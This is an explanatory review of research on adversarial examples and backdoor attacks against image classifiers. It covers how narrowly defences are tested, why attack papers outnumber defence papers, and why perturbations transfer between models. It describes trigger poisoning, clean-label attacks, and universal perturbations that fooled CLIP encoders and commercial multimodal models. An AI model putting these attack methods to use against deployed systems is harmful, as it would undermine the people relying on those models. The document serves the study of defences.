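# How well adversarial and backdoor defences generalise across datasets and architectures

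## What does it mean for a defence to generalise?

Adversarial examples and backdoors are two ways for an attacker to make a machine-learning model fail. Much of the research on them concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "stop sign". Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences alone, nearly all of them from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Such papers usually report results on a few datasets, networks and attacks. A defence generalises if it works about as well on other datasets, networks and attacks.

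### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, after training is over, so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network that had classified the original correctly labelled the altered version a gibbon. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and a person still sees the same panda.

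The definition has to limit the change, because otherwise an attacker could paste in a photograph of a gibbon. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial perturbation of an image x with true label y as a change δ, from a set Δ of permitted changes, for which the model's top-scoring class on x + δ is not y. The most common choice of Δ allows each pixel value to change by at most some ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, *RobustBench* sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

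Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why small changes to the input can have a large effect. If there are n inputs and the average weight has size m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the output by εmn. This movement grows with n even though the cap on the change to each input stays fixed. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so shifting each one by 8/255 moves the output by about 96 times the size of the average weight.

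### Backdoor attacks

In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the model behaves normally unless a chosen pattern appears in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs. They added stop signs bearing a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. The network classified about 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. It also classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office as a speed-limit sign when a Post-it was stuck to it.

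The yellow square is the *trigger* and "speed limit" is the *target label*. The *poisoning rate* is usually the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, but *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones instead of by the total. If 5,000 images in a set of 50,000 are poisoned, the rate is 11% by that definition and 10% by the usual one. The difference hardly matters at the low rates that most studies use.

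Gu and colleagues' attack is *dirty-label*, because the poisoned images carry wrong labels, and anyone inspecting the training data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Clean-label* attacks avoid this. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) give an example in which the target label is "bird" and the attacker poisons only pictures of birds, leaving their labels unchanged. Just stamping a trigger on the birds does not work well. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class, presumably because the network could already recognise the images without the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, making it hard to classify without making its label look wrong. The trigger then became the easiest thing for the network to learn.

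### What the measures leave out

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a backdoor with trigger function T and target label t, Turner and colleagues define it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f(T(x)) is the model's answer to the image with the trigger added. The condition y ≠ t drops images that belong to the target class anyway. In a test set with ten equal classes those are a tenth of the total, and without the condition a perfectly healthy model would have an ASR of 10%.

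Neither number means much alone. Suppose a backdoored ten-class model goes through several defences, with these invented results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 94% | 99% |
| After a good defence | 92% | 4% |
| After a defence that leaves it guessing at random | 10% | 10% |
| After a defence that leaves it answering "frog" to everything (the target is "bird") | 10% | 0% |

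The useless frog model scores best on ASR alone, and leaving the backdoor in place scores best on clean accuracy alone. ASR alone becomes more misleading as the number of classes grows, because random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an ASR of only 0.1%. When Abad and colleagues ran defences on a 1,000-class dataset, several had near-zero clean accuracy. They also found that about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, with a clean accuracy.

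Some researchers fold the two numbers into one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, use a *defence effectiveness rate*:

DER = (drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

with any negative drop counted as zero. The good defence in the table gets 0.965 and doing nothing gets 0.5. Random guessing gets 0.525 and the frog model 0.575, which is low, as it should be, but still better than doing nothing. It seems safer to read the two numbers side by side.

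For adversarial examples the main measure is *robust accuracy*: the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. The frog model cannot cheat here, because only correct answers count, and it gets 10%. The weakness lies elsewhere. Nobody can check every permitted change on a network of realistic size, so researchers run attacks and count the images that survive. As Croce and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper bound, and a feeble attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Hence the importance of *adaptive attacks*, which their designers build with knowledge of the defence they face. (Wu and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for something else, the share of images with a trigger that the model still assigns to their true class. That is a measure of recovery from a backdoor.)

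### Kinds of defence

Most defences against adversarial examples either train the model on such examples (adversarial training) or clean up the input before the model classifies it. Backdoor defences are more varied, and what they can do depends on when they act.

Before training, the defender tries to find the poisoned samples in the dataset. Turner and colleagues built a crude filter to do this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it on 50,000 training images, of which 100 were poisoned, and ranked the images by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. About 20 of the 300 or so worst matches were poisoned, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The filter relies on wrong labels, so clean-label poisoning removes the signal it uses.

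During training, the defender also controls the learning process. Wu and colleagues describe methods that replace ordinary training with several steps, which flag suspicious samples and learn from the rest, either at the same time or alternately.

After training, the defender has a model, perhaps downloaded from an unknown source, and usually a small set of clean images. One task at this stage is to detect whether the model contains a backdoor. Detection methods should be measured by how many backdoored models they catch and how many clean ones they wrongly flag. The other task is to remove the backdoor, either by pruning (deleting the neurons that seem to carry it) or by fine-tuning (training a little further on clean images). Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, 33% act during it, and few act before it. Wu and colleagues add another stage, inference,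 for methods that screen each input to the model in use.

### The usual datasets and architectures

Six image collections recur. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, at 32 × 32 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, but in 100 classes of 600. GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark (Stallkamp and Igel, 2011), has more than 50,000 images of signs in 43 classes. The originals vary in size, and Wu and colleagues use them at 32 × 32. Tiny ImageNet has 110,000 labelled training and test photographs in 200 classes, at 64 × 64. ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually crop to 224 × 224.

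These differences change the attack as well as the task. A 3 × 3 pixel trigger covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but about 0.02% of a typical ImageNet-1K image. A clean-label attack can poison only images of the target class, and Abad and colleagues note that each CIFAR-100 class is 1% of the data. A clean-label attack that poisons 5% of the training set is therefore possible on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

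Most of the networks are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as one from the ResNet or VGG families, slides the same small filters across the whole image, so each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer below. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates every patch with a weighted mix of information from all the patches. ViT-B/16, a common version, uses patches 16 pixels wide.

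### The generalisation gap of a defence

A *setting* here means one combination of dataset, architecture, attack and attack strength. A defence's generalisation gap is the difference between its results in the settings its developers used and its results in new ones.

A defence's results in each setting should be compared with those of the undefended model in that setting, because some settings are harder than others even without an attacker. Wu and colleagues trained the same convolutional network, PreAct-ResNet18, on clean data and got 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Suppose a defence leaves clean accuracy at 92% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are 37 points apart, but the defence lowers accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and less than three on Tiny ImageNet, so its effect on clean accuracy is similar on both. If the same defence cut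 the attack success rate from 99% to 4% on CIFAR-10 but only from 99% to 60% on Tiny ImageNet, there would be a large gap in how well it protects the two models.

Abad and colleagues propose a single score for how consistent a defence is across datasets. They average the defence's ASR over the datasets, then measure how far each dataset's ASR lies from that mean on average. A score of zero means the ASR is the same on every dataset. The score ignores clean accuracy, so a defence can score well while ruining the model's performance on clean inputs. Of the three defences that scored closest to zero, two wiped out nearly all the model's clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and the third failed to run on that dataset.

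A defence's ability to generalise is different from the generalisation gap of ordinary machine learning, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training images and its accuracy on unseen images from the same source. A defended CIFAR-10 model might have no such gap even if the defence that produced it fails on traffic signs. There is also much less evidence for judging whether a defence generalises. Testing it on three datasets gives a sample of only three, whereas CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about half a percentage point.

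### Rerunning a method and reusing a trained component

People who say that a defence "transfers" can mean two quite different things.

One is *rerunning a method*, which means applying its procedure afresh to a new dataset or model. A pruning defence, for instance, is given the new network and some clean images from the new dataset, and works out again which neurons to delete. When this fails, the cause is something fixed in the procedure, such as a threshold or learning rate that suited the old setting, an assumption about how a backdoor appears inside a network, or a computation that takes too long on a million images. Some of these faults are easy to repair. Abad and colleagues reran defences with the default values in their published code, and concede that several would probably have done better with tuning.

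The other is *reusing a trained component*, which means taking something already fitted to one dataset or model and applying it unchanged to another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a defence against adversarial examples that combines a standard classifier with a pretrained denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. A denoiser trained on small photographs of animals may well smear the numerals on a speed-limit sign. Adjusting a threshold would not fix this, because the denoiser needs new training data.

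Some cases mix the two. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored US traffic-sign network to Swedish signs by retraining the last layers and leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. Part of the backdoor survived in the reused layers. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor.

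The distinction between reusing an output and rerunning a method matters most when comparing attacks with defences. An attacker who tries adversarial examples from one model on another is reusing an output, while a researcher who runs a pruning defence on a new network is rerunning a method. If the attack succeeds and the defence fails, that doesn't show that attacks generalise better, because the two tests measure different things. A fair comparison would also rerun a backdoor attack on the new network, with newly poisoned data and a newly trained backdoor.

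## How narrowly are defences tested compared with attacks?

There is good evidence that backdoor defences are tested on only a few small datasets. There is little evidence for the common claim that attacks, by contrast, have been shown to work almost anywhere, and in at least one line of attack research the testing is also narrow.

### What papers on backdoor defences test

Abad and colleagues manually recorded the datasets, networks, attacks and poisoning rates in each of their 183 papers. The papers usually use three datasets, and few use more than six. Most use one to three types of network and one to five attacks. A paper that reports results for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet counts as covering one type, because all three are classed as ResNets.

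Papers also tend to use the same datasets and architectures. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset and the ResNet family the most common type of network, while ImageNet-1K appears in only about 20% of papers. Abad and colleagues also sorted 160 of the defences by the kind of data they handle. They found that 140 handle a single kind, usually images, and 20 handle more than one, such as images and text. Fourteen of those 20 work on the model's weights, which a defender can inspect regardless of the type of input.

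The attacks are mostly old. The two most common, BadNets (the Post-it attack on traffic signs) and Blended (which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture), both date from 2017. Abad and colleagues date SIG, the newest of the five most common attacks, to 2021, but they cite an unrelated paper, and SIG dates from 2019. Most of the attacks are dirty-label with a visible trigger, and only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of how well hidden the attack is. Poisoning rates cluster at 1% and 5%. The defences that researchers most often use for comparison date from 2021 or earlier, so a defence published in 2025 could look like the best available after beating methods at least four years old.

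Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that over 73% of defences are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion they say that 73% are evaluated "only on" those two. The conclusion cannot be right, because their other counts give three as the usual number of datasets per paper. If 73% of papers used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, each of those papers would have one or two datasets. At least 36.5% of all papers would then have the same number, either one or two, while at most 27% could have three. The introduction's wording fits the counts and supports the milder finding that nearly three quarters of papers include at least one of these two easy datasets, often alongside others.

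About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The other 42% or so presented defences at leading conferences without this test. Abad and colleagues write elsewhere that such tests almost never happen, but their own count contradicts this. The count also doesn't distinguish determined attempts to break a defence from token ones.

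The survey leaves out journals and smaller conferences, though papers there probably don't test defences much more broadly. It also covers only backdoor defences, so it doesn't show how narrowly researchers test defences against adversarial examples.

### Do attack papers test more widely?

Attack papers seem to outnumber defence papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, labelled the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy as attack or defence, according to each work's main contribution. After removing duplicates and works that were neither, Zhang had 1,162 papers, with 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. A further set of surveys gave a mean ratio of 2.15.

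These ratios are based on paper counts, so they don't show how many datasets each paper uses. Researchers could publish twice as many attacks as defences and still test every attack only on CIFAR-10.

Even as counts of papers, the ratios are unreliable. The 2.15 figure is an average of 15 ratios, and averaging ratios exaggerates any lean towards attacks. For example, if one survey cites two attacks per defence and another cites two defences per attack, they balance, but their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys instead gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to one.

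The ratio of 1.24 attack papers to each defence paper depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on defences with a mathematical guarantee, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the overall ratio is 1.40. Excluding only the first review lowers it to 1.10, and excluding only the second raises it to 1.92. None of the 16 reviews is specifically about backdoors.

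The balance between attack and defence papers also varies by research community. Security venues in Zhang's collection have far more attack papers than defence papers, but four of the largest AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) have slightly more defence papers. Computer-vision conferences also have more attack papers, with 4.64 for each defence paper at CVPR.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, surveyed work on robots controlled by large pretrained models and found more attacks than defences in studies directly about such robots (50 versus 36). The full survey includes 58 attack records and 61 defence records, but 22 of the defences come from neighbouring areas such as autonomous driving, compared with only three of the attacks.

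| Papers counted | Attack | Defence | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, cited in 16 reviews | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| The same, security venues only | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| The same, AI venues only | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Zhang, cited in 15 further surveys, added together | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, all records | 58 | 61 | 0.95 |
| Liu and colleagues, core studies only | 50 | 36 | 1.39 |

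A direct comparison would need a count of datasets per attack paper, like the one Abad and colleagues made for defences, but there appears to be none for adversarial examples or backdoors. Some indirect evidence comes from model stealing, in which an attacker queries someone else's model and trains a copy on the answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Only a small fraction of these attacks can be compared with one another, because they assume different things about what the attacker knows and can do. Nobody has studied several of the combinations of assumptions, and a quarter of the combinations appear in only one or two papers. These gaps concern the attacker's circumstances, not the datasets.

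The evidence about datasets is more direct for one-pixel attacks, which change a single pixel to make a classifier fail. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, graded 32 studies by the diversity of their datasets. Most got the lowest grade, meaning a single dataset or a very limited choice, and only four got the highest. MNIST and CIFAR-10 dominate, and almost all the networks are convolutional. Some of the 32 studies concern defences, but there is little sign in the review that attack researchers test more broadly than defence researchers.

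Testing on small images also makes the one-pixel attack look stronger. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.002% of one at 224 × 224. Morshed and colleagues report that the most common method for finding the right pixel often succeeds at low resolution but requires a lot of computation at high resolution. A success rate measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a hospital's or carmaker's images, which is the same complaint that people make about tests of defences.

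Attacks may seem to work broadly because readers add up the results of many narrow papers. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers, speech recognisers, robots and hospital software, but these are mostly different attacks, each built for its own target. Together they show that many kinds of system are vulnerable, not that any one attack would work across all of them.

### One success and success everywhere

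An attack paper needs only one working example, because an attack that succeeds on one network shows that the network is vulnerable, whatever later tests find. A defence paper implies that its method will also protect a reader's own model, on the reader's own data, against future attacks, and no finite list of tests can establish that. Zhang calls attack claims existential (there is a case where this works) and defence claims universal (this works in every case).

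When researchers run only a few tests, an attack that usually fails can be almost as likely to yield a publishable result as a defence that usually works. Suppose a defence works in 80% of all settings and its developers test it in three settings picked at random. It has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of working in all three. An attack that works in only 20% of settings has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Three passes out of three are also weak evidence for a defence, because one that fails in a fifth of settings would pass all three tests about half the time. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because developers choose their own settings and can adjust the defence until it works in them.

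A defence can also fail on the same dataset and network when someone invents a better attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine adversarial-example defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and got around seven. Attackers normally find adversarial examples by following the gradient, which tells them how changing each pixel would affect the model's error. Some defences only make the gradient unreliable, so the usual attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that did not need a reliable gradient. They concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

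In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that a defence against adversarial examples now has to be almost perfect to be published, while reviewers let attack papers make generous assumptions. Their main example is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests for records to disguise the one that matters. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detection model, which hospital staff are unlikely to have. It works best when the attacker also knows the whole access log, which averages 82,498 requests a week. With knowledge of only part of the log, the attacker still hid the important request 70% of the time, down from 77%, but success at keeping the extra requests from being flagged fell from 100% to 25%. Eykholt and colleagues point out that even partial knowledge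 here means about 25,000 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 a week.

The criticism of attack papers seems fair. The claim that defences face near-perfect standards is harder to reconcile with the backdoor literature, where about 42% of defences got into leading conferences without considering an adaptive attacker. Perhaps reviewers are tougher on defences against adversarial examples, after so many of them broke. Asking more of a defence than of an attack is also reasonable, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness. But strictness about the strength of the attack is separate from strictness about the range of datasets, so a reviewer can insist on a powerful adaptive attack and still accept results on CIFAR-10 alone.

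The logical asymmetry also excuses narrow testing in attack papers less often than it might seem. One example is enough to show that a particular system is breakable, but a claim that a new attack is stronger than its rivals, or that it works on most models, needs as wide a range of settings as a defence would. The idea that attacks generalise better than defences is itself a general claim, so a collection of single successes cannot support it. Defence researchers could also make narrower claims. For example, three or four datasets could reasonably support the claim "This removes patch triggers from ResNets trained on small photographs".

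### Why researchers publish more attacks

Zhang attributes the surplus of attack papers mainly to incentives. Novelty is easier to achieve with attacks because every new model or product is a new target, and showing that a known technique works on it can be enough for a paper. When the GPT models came out, for instance, researchers produced a surge of papers on how to tell whether a given text was in a language model's training data, many with weak evaluations.

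Publication also favours attacks, because finding a vulnerability in a trusted system makes a clearer and more surprising paper than showing that a defence survived every attack its developers tried. A later paper can also overturn the defence's result. An old attack can remain a respected discovery about how models behave even after the exploit stops working.

The resources needed to build and test defences probably also help to explain why defences are in short supply and narrowly tested. An attacker with ordinary laboratory equipment can reconstruct parts of a neural network by measuring the power use or electromagnetic emissions of the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip. In testing, every extra dataset or network multiplies the number of models to train. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing to rerun a small selection of defences.

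All of this is plausible, but Zhang infers it from remarks in the reviews and does not measure incentives directly. The difference between security and AI venues offers some support, since it suggests that what a community rewards affects what it publishes. But the two communities also study different problems, which could produce the same difference. The surplus may also be smaller than it appears, since companies have reasons to keep their defences private and a count of published papers misses an unknown amount of defensive work.

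One objection Zhang considers is that a surplus of attacks is healthy, because nobody can defend a system before learning how it fails, and premature defences could give false confidence. Attack research also sometimes shows that a threat is smaller than people thought. Zhang replies that researchers have had years to map adversarial examples, model stealing and several other threats, and that the gap between attacks and defences widened as the field grew, when an early phase of exploration should have been ending. The first point is stronger than the second, because the widening gap is a total for all of AI security, and new targets kept appearing throughout the period. Attacks could stay ahead overall even if defences were catching up on every older problem.

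The other objection is that there are already enough defence papers but too few defences in use. Many methods slow a system down, make it less accurate or need hardware changes, and another paper would not fix that. Zhang partly agrees and broadens the proposal to include engineering and maintenance, but adds that outsiders cannot check or build on defences known only inside companies. The backdoor literature gives this objection some support, since only about 5% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed report how long the defence takes to run. An engineer protecting a large transformer would learn little from a paper that gives results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and no running time.

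## Why do attacks carry over to new models and datasets?

An attacker can make a perturbation on one model and use it unchanged on others, or repeat a poisoning procedure on each new dataset so that the model trained on it learns its own backdoor. Both often work, but for different reasons and within different limits.

### Why a perturbation made on one model fools another

An attacker who cannot see inside a *target* model can make adversarial examples on a *surrogate*, a similar model they do have, and then try them on the target.

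In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an attack can carry over even if the two models have little in common. Suppose every weight in both models has size m, and the weights have the same sign for a share p of the n inputs. Pushing every input by ε in the direction that harms the surrogate also harms the target on pn inputs, but helps it on the other (1 − p)n. The target's output therefore moves by εmn(2p − 1). If only half the signs match, as expected for unrelated models, the pushes cancel out. If 60% match, the target's output moves a fifth as far as the surrogate's. For a 32 × 32 colour image and a limit of 8/255, that is still about 19m.

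Real networks are not linear, but the usual explanation for them is similar. Networks trained on similar data come to rely on similar features, including faint patterns that people don't notice, so a change that disrupts those features in one network tends to disrupt them in another. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of this kind and points out that researchers tested most of them with larger perturbations or weaker target models than are now standard.

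*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that shared training data helps attacks carry over. The researchers used an existing attack, FFT, to make a range of ImageNet classifiers label images as a hen. The attack succeeded on 65.3% of images on average with a surrogate trained on ImageNet, but on only 11.2% with CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and captions on the web instead of from a fixed list of classes. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so training data may not fully explain the gap.

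### One perturbation for many images

A *universal* perturbation is one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for a single image. The broadest demonstration so far is X-Transfer, an attack on CLIP models described in *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025).

A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes the numbers for a picture resemble those for its caption. The model can then sort pictures into classes it was never trained to recognise, by checking which class name best matches the picture. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP image encoder to process the pictures.

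X-Transfer searches for a pattern that, when added to any image, moves an encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 12/255. Each step optimises it against a quarter of a library of 16, 32 or 64 public encoders, favouring those it currently affects least, so the pattern cannot depend on the quirks of one model.

Huang and colleagues then tried the pattern on nine encoders outside the library. They define the success rate as the share of its original score that a model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 22% counts as 63%. The results below are averages over the nine encoders.

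| Dataset | 1 surrogate | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 72.3% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 49.9% | 74.8% | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 26.3% | 52.1% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
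| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 19.2% | 46.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| Average | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

The best earlier universal perturbation averaged 51.6%. Choosing encoders at random from the library of 16 still gave 66.9%, so about nine tenths of the gain over a single surrogate comes from using more surrogates rather than from the selection rule that Huang and colleagues credit.

X-Transfer's success rate on CIFAR-10 is more impressive than it looks, because it is close to what a pattern would achieve by making a model classify every image as a ship. The model would still be right on the tenth of the images that show ships, so with a clean accuracy of 90%, the success rate would be 89%.

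The pattern led one of OpenAI's encoders to classify 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as "ship", 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as "ray" (the fish) and 76.0% of traffic signs as an ice warning. This helps to explain why a single pattern works on so many images. The encoder responds to the pattern as if it were an object, and that response outweighs its response to the rest of the image. On ImageNet the wrong answers were more varied, and the most common, "jay", accounted for only 18.0% of images.

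The pattern seems to depend much more on the surrogate models than on the pictures used to make it. Most of the patterns look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but when Huang and colleagues used encoders specialised for satellite images, the patterns looked like satellite images, whether the pictures came from a satellite collection or from ImageNet. Replacing ImageNet with another photo collection in the main attack lowered the average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

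The pattern also carried over to other tasks, though less well. With 64 surrogates, it cut scores for matching pictures with captions by 66% to 72%. Huang and colleagues tested four systems that combine an image encoder with a language model, on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Scores fell by about 38% on average across the 16 tests, half the drop for classification. The drops ranged from 4.0% for MiniGPT-4 to 67.3% for BLIP2, both on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs. These two systems use the same type of image encoder, so other parts of a system evidently affect how vulnerable it is.

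The nine test encoders are all CLIP models or close variants. Four were built by the same method and on the same data as surrogates in the largest library. The other five are OpenAI's, and none of the surrogates were trained on OpenAI's training collection. X-Transfer beat the earlier attacks on all nine, so similarity to the surrogates in that library cannot explain the whole result. Still, the result is stronger evidence about CLIP models than about image models in general.

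### From CLIP to ordinary classifiers

Xu and colleagues' own attack, UnivIntruder, carries over to models that differ more from the one used to create it. It uses a single CLIP model to make a universal perturbation that pushes ordinary classifiers towards a class the attacker chooses. The attacker needs the names of the target's classes but not its training data. The attack's average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 67.1% on ImageNet.

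These perturbations measure up to 32/255, four times the *RobustBench* limit for CIFAR-10 and eight times its limit for ImageNet. Volunteers could usually see them. At 16/255, the average on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.1%.

Xu and colleagues also tried 100 altered images on commercial systems, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the attacker's object, a hen, for 80 of them, GPT-4 for 64 and GPT-4o for 54. Some of these answers also named the real object, and only 16 of GPT-4o's mentioned the hen alone. In another 24 cases GPT-4o recognised the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture. All three models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

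### Adversarially trained models resist most of this

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on two ImageNet classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially. With perturbations limited to 4/255, 11 of the attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the normally trained model, but none reached 17% against the adversarially trained one.

Square, which repeatedly queries the target instead of using a surrogate, had the highest figure, 16%. The nine attacks that only reuse perturbations from a surrogate all stayed below 3%, and below 20% even with a perturbation size of 16/255.

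A defence that mixes an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one ranked second on the *RobustBench* leaderboard for ImageNet, yet several attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older and lower-ranked models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that perturbations from ordinary surrogate models carried over to the ordinary network in the mixture.

Huang and colleagues found a similar result with CLIP. X-Transfer's success rate averaged only 13.4% and 6.6% against two adversarially trained encoders. But when they replaced the faint pattern with a patch whose pixels could take any value, the success rate was about 96% on both, as high as on undefended encoders. The adversarially trained encoders had been trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, not patches.

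UnivIntruder's success rate fell to between 15% and 30% against 13 defended CIFAR-10 models. This rate understates the damage because it counts only images classified as the attacker's chosen class. The models' average accuracy dropped from about 91% to 60%, which isn't surprising because the perturbations were four times larger than the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### What happens when the surrogate is adversarially trained?

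All the reused perturbations in these tests came from undefended surrogates. An attacker could instead download an adversarially trained model to use as the surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compares the two choices using nine attacks and 181 models. The table gives the share of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the attacks. The defended surrogate in each case has middling robustness.

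| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

Attacks work better when the surrogate and the target are both defended or both undefended. Tests that use only undefended surrogates therefore make defended models look safer than they are. But a matching surrogate added only 9 percentage points of error on defended CIFAR-10 models, compared with 71 on undefended ones.

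Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern. Robust surrogates raised attack success against robust targets by about 6 points on average, but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended target. The best result against the strongest model was 12.6%. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. This fits the idea that perturbations carry over between models that rely on the same features.

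*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) found that perturbations made with adversarially trained surrogates carried over better to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. The study used eight surrogates and sixteen larger targets, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Switching from ordinary to adversarially trained surrogates cut the average accuracy of ordinary targets from 32.9% to 26.6%, and that of adversarially trained targets from 48.1% to 13.2%. Awad and colleagues conclude that defending one model can make others less safe, because it gives attackers a better surrogate.

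Their explanation is that adversarial training makes models rely on whole objects, which many models recognise, instead of fine textures. They illustrate this with maps of the pixels that influence a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feathers and background. A few such maps make the explanation plausible but don't test it.

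For undefended targets, this result contradicts the other two. A likely reason is that Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates to resist only very small changes, of up to 2/255. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) varied this limit while keeping the architecture and attack the same. Against an undefended target, attacks made with an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 41.2% of images. The success rate was 88.4% with a surrogate trained at 0.5/255 and 78.4% with one trained at 2/255, but only 44.4% with one trained at 8/255. Mild adversarial training therefore makes a surrogate much more effective, but most of this advantage disappears as the training gets stronger.

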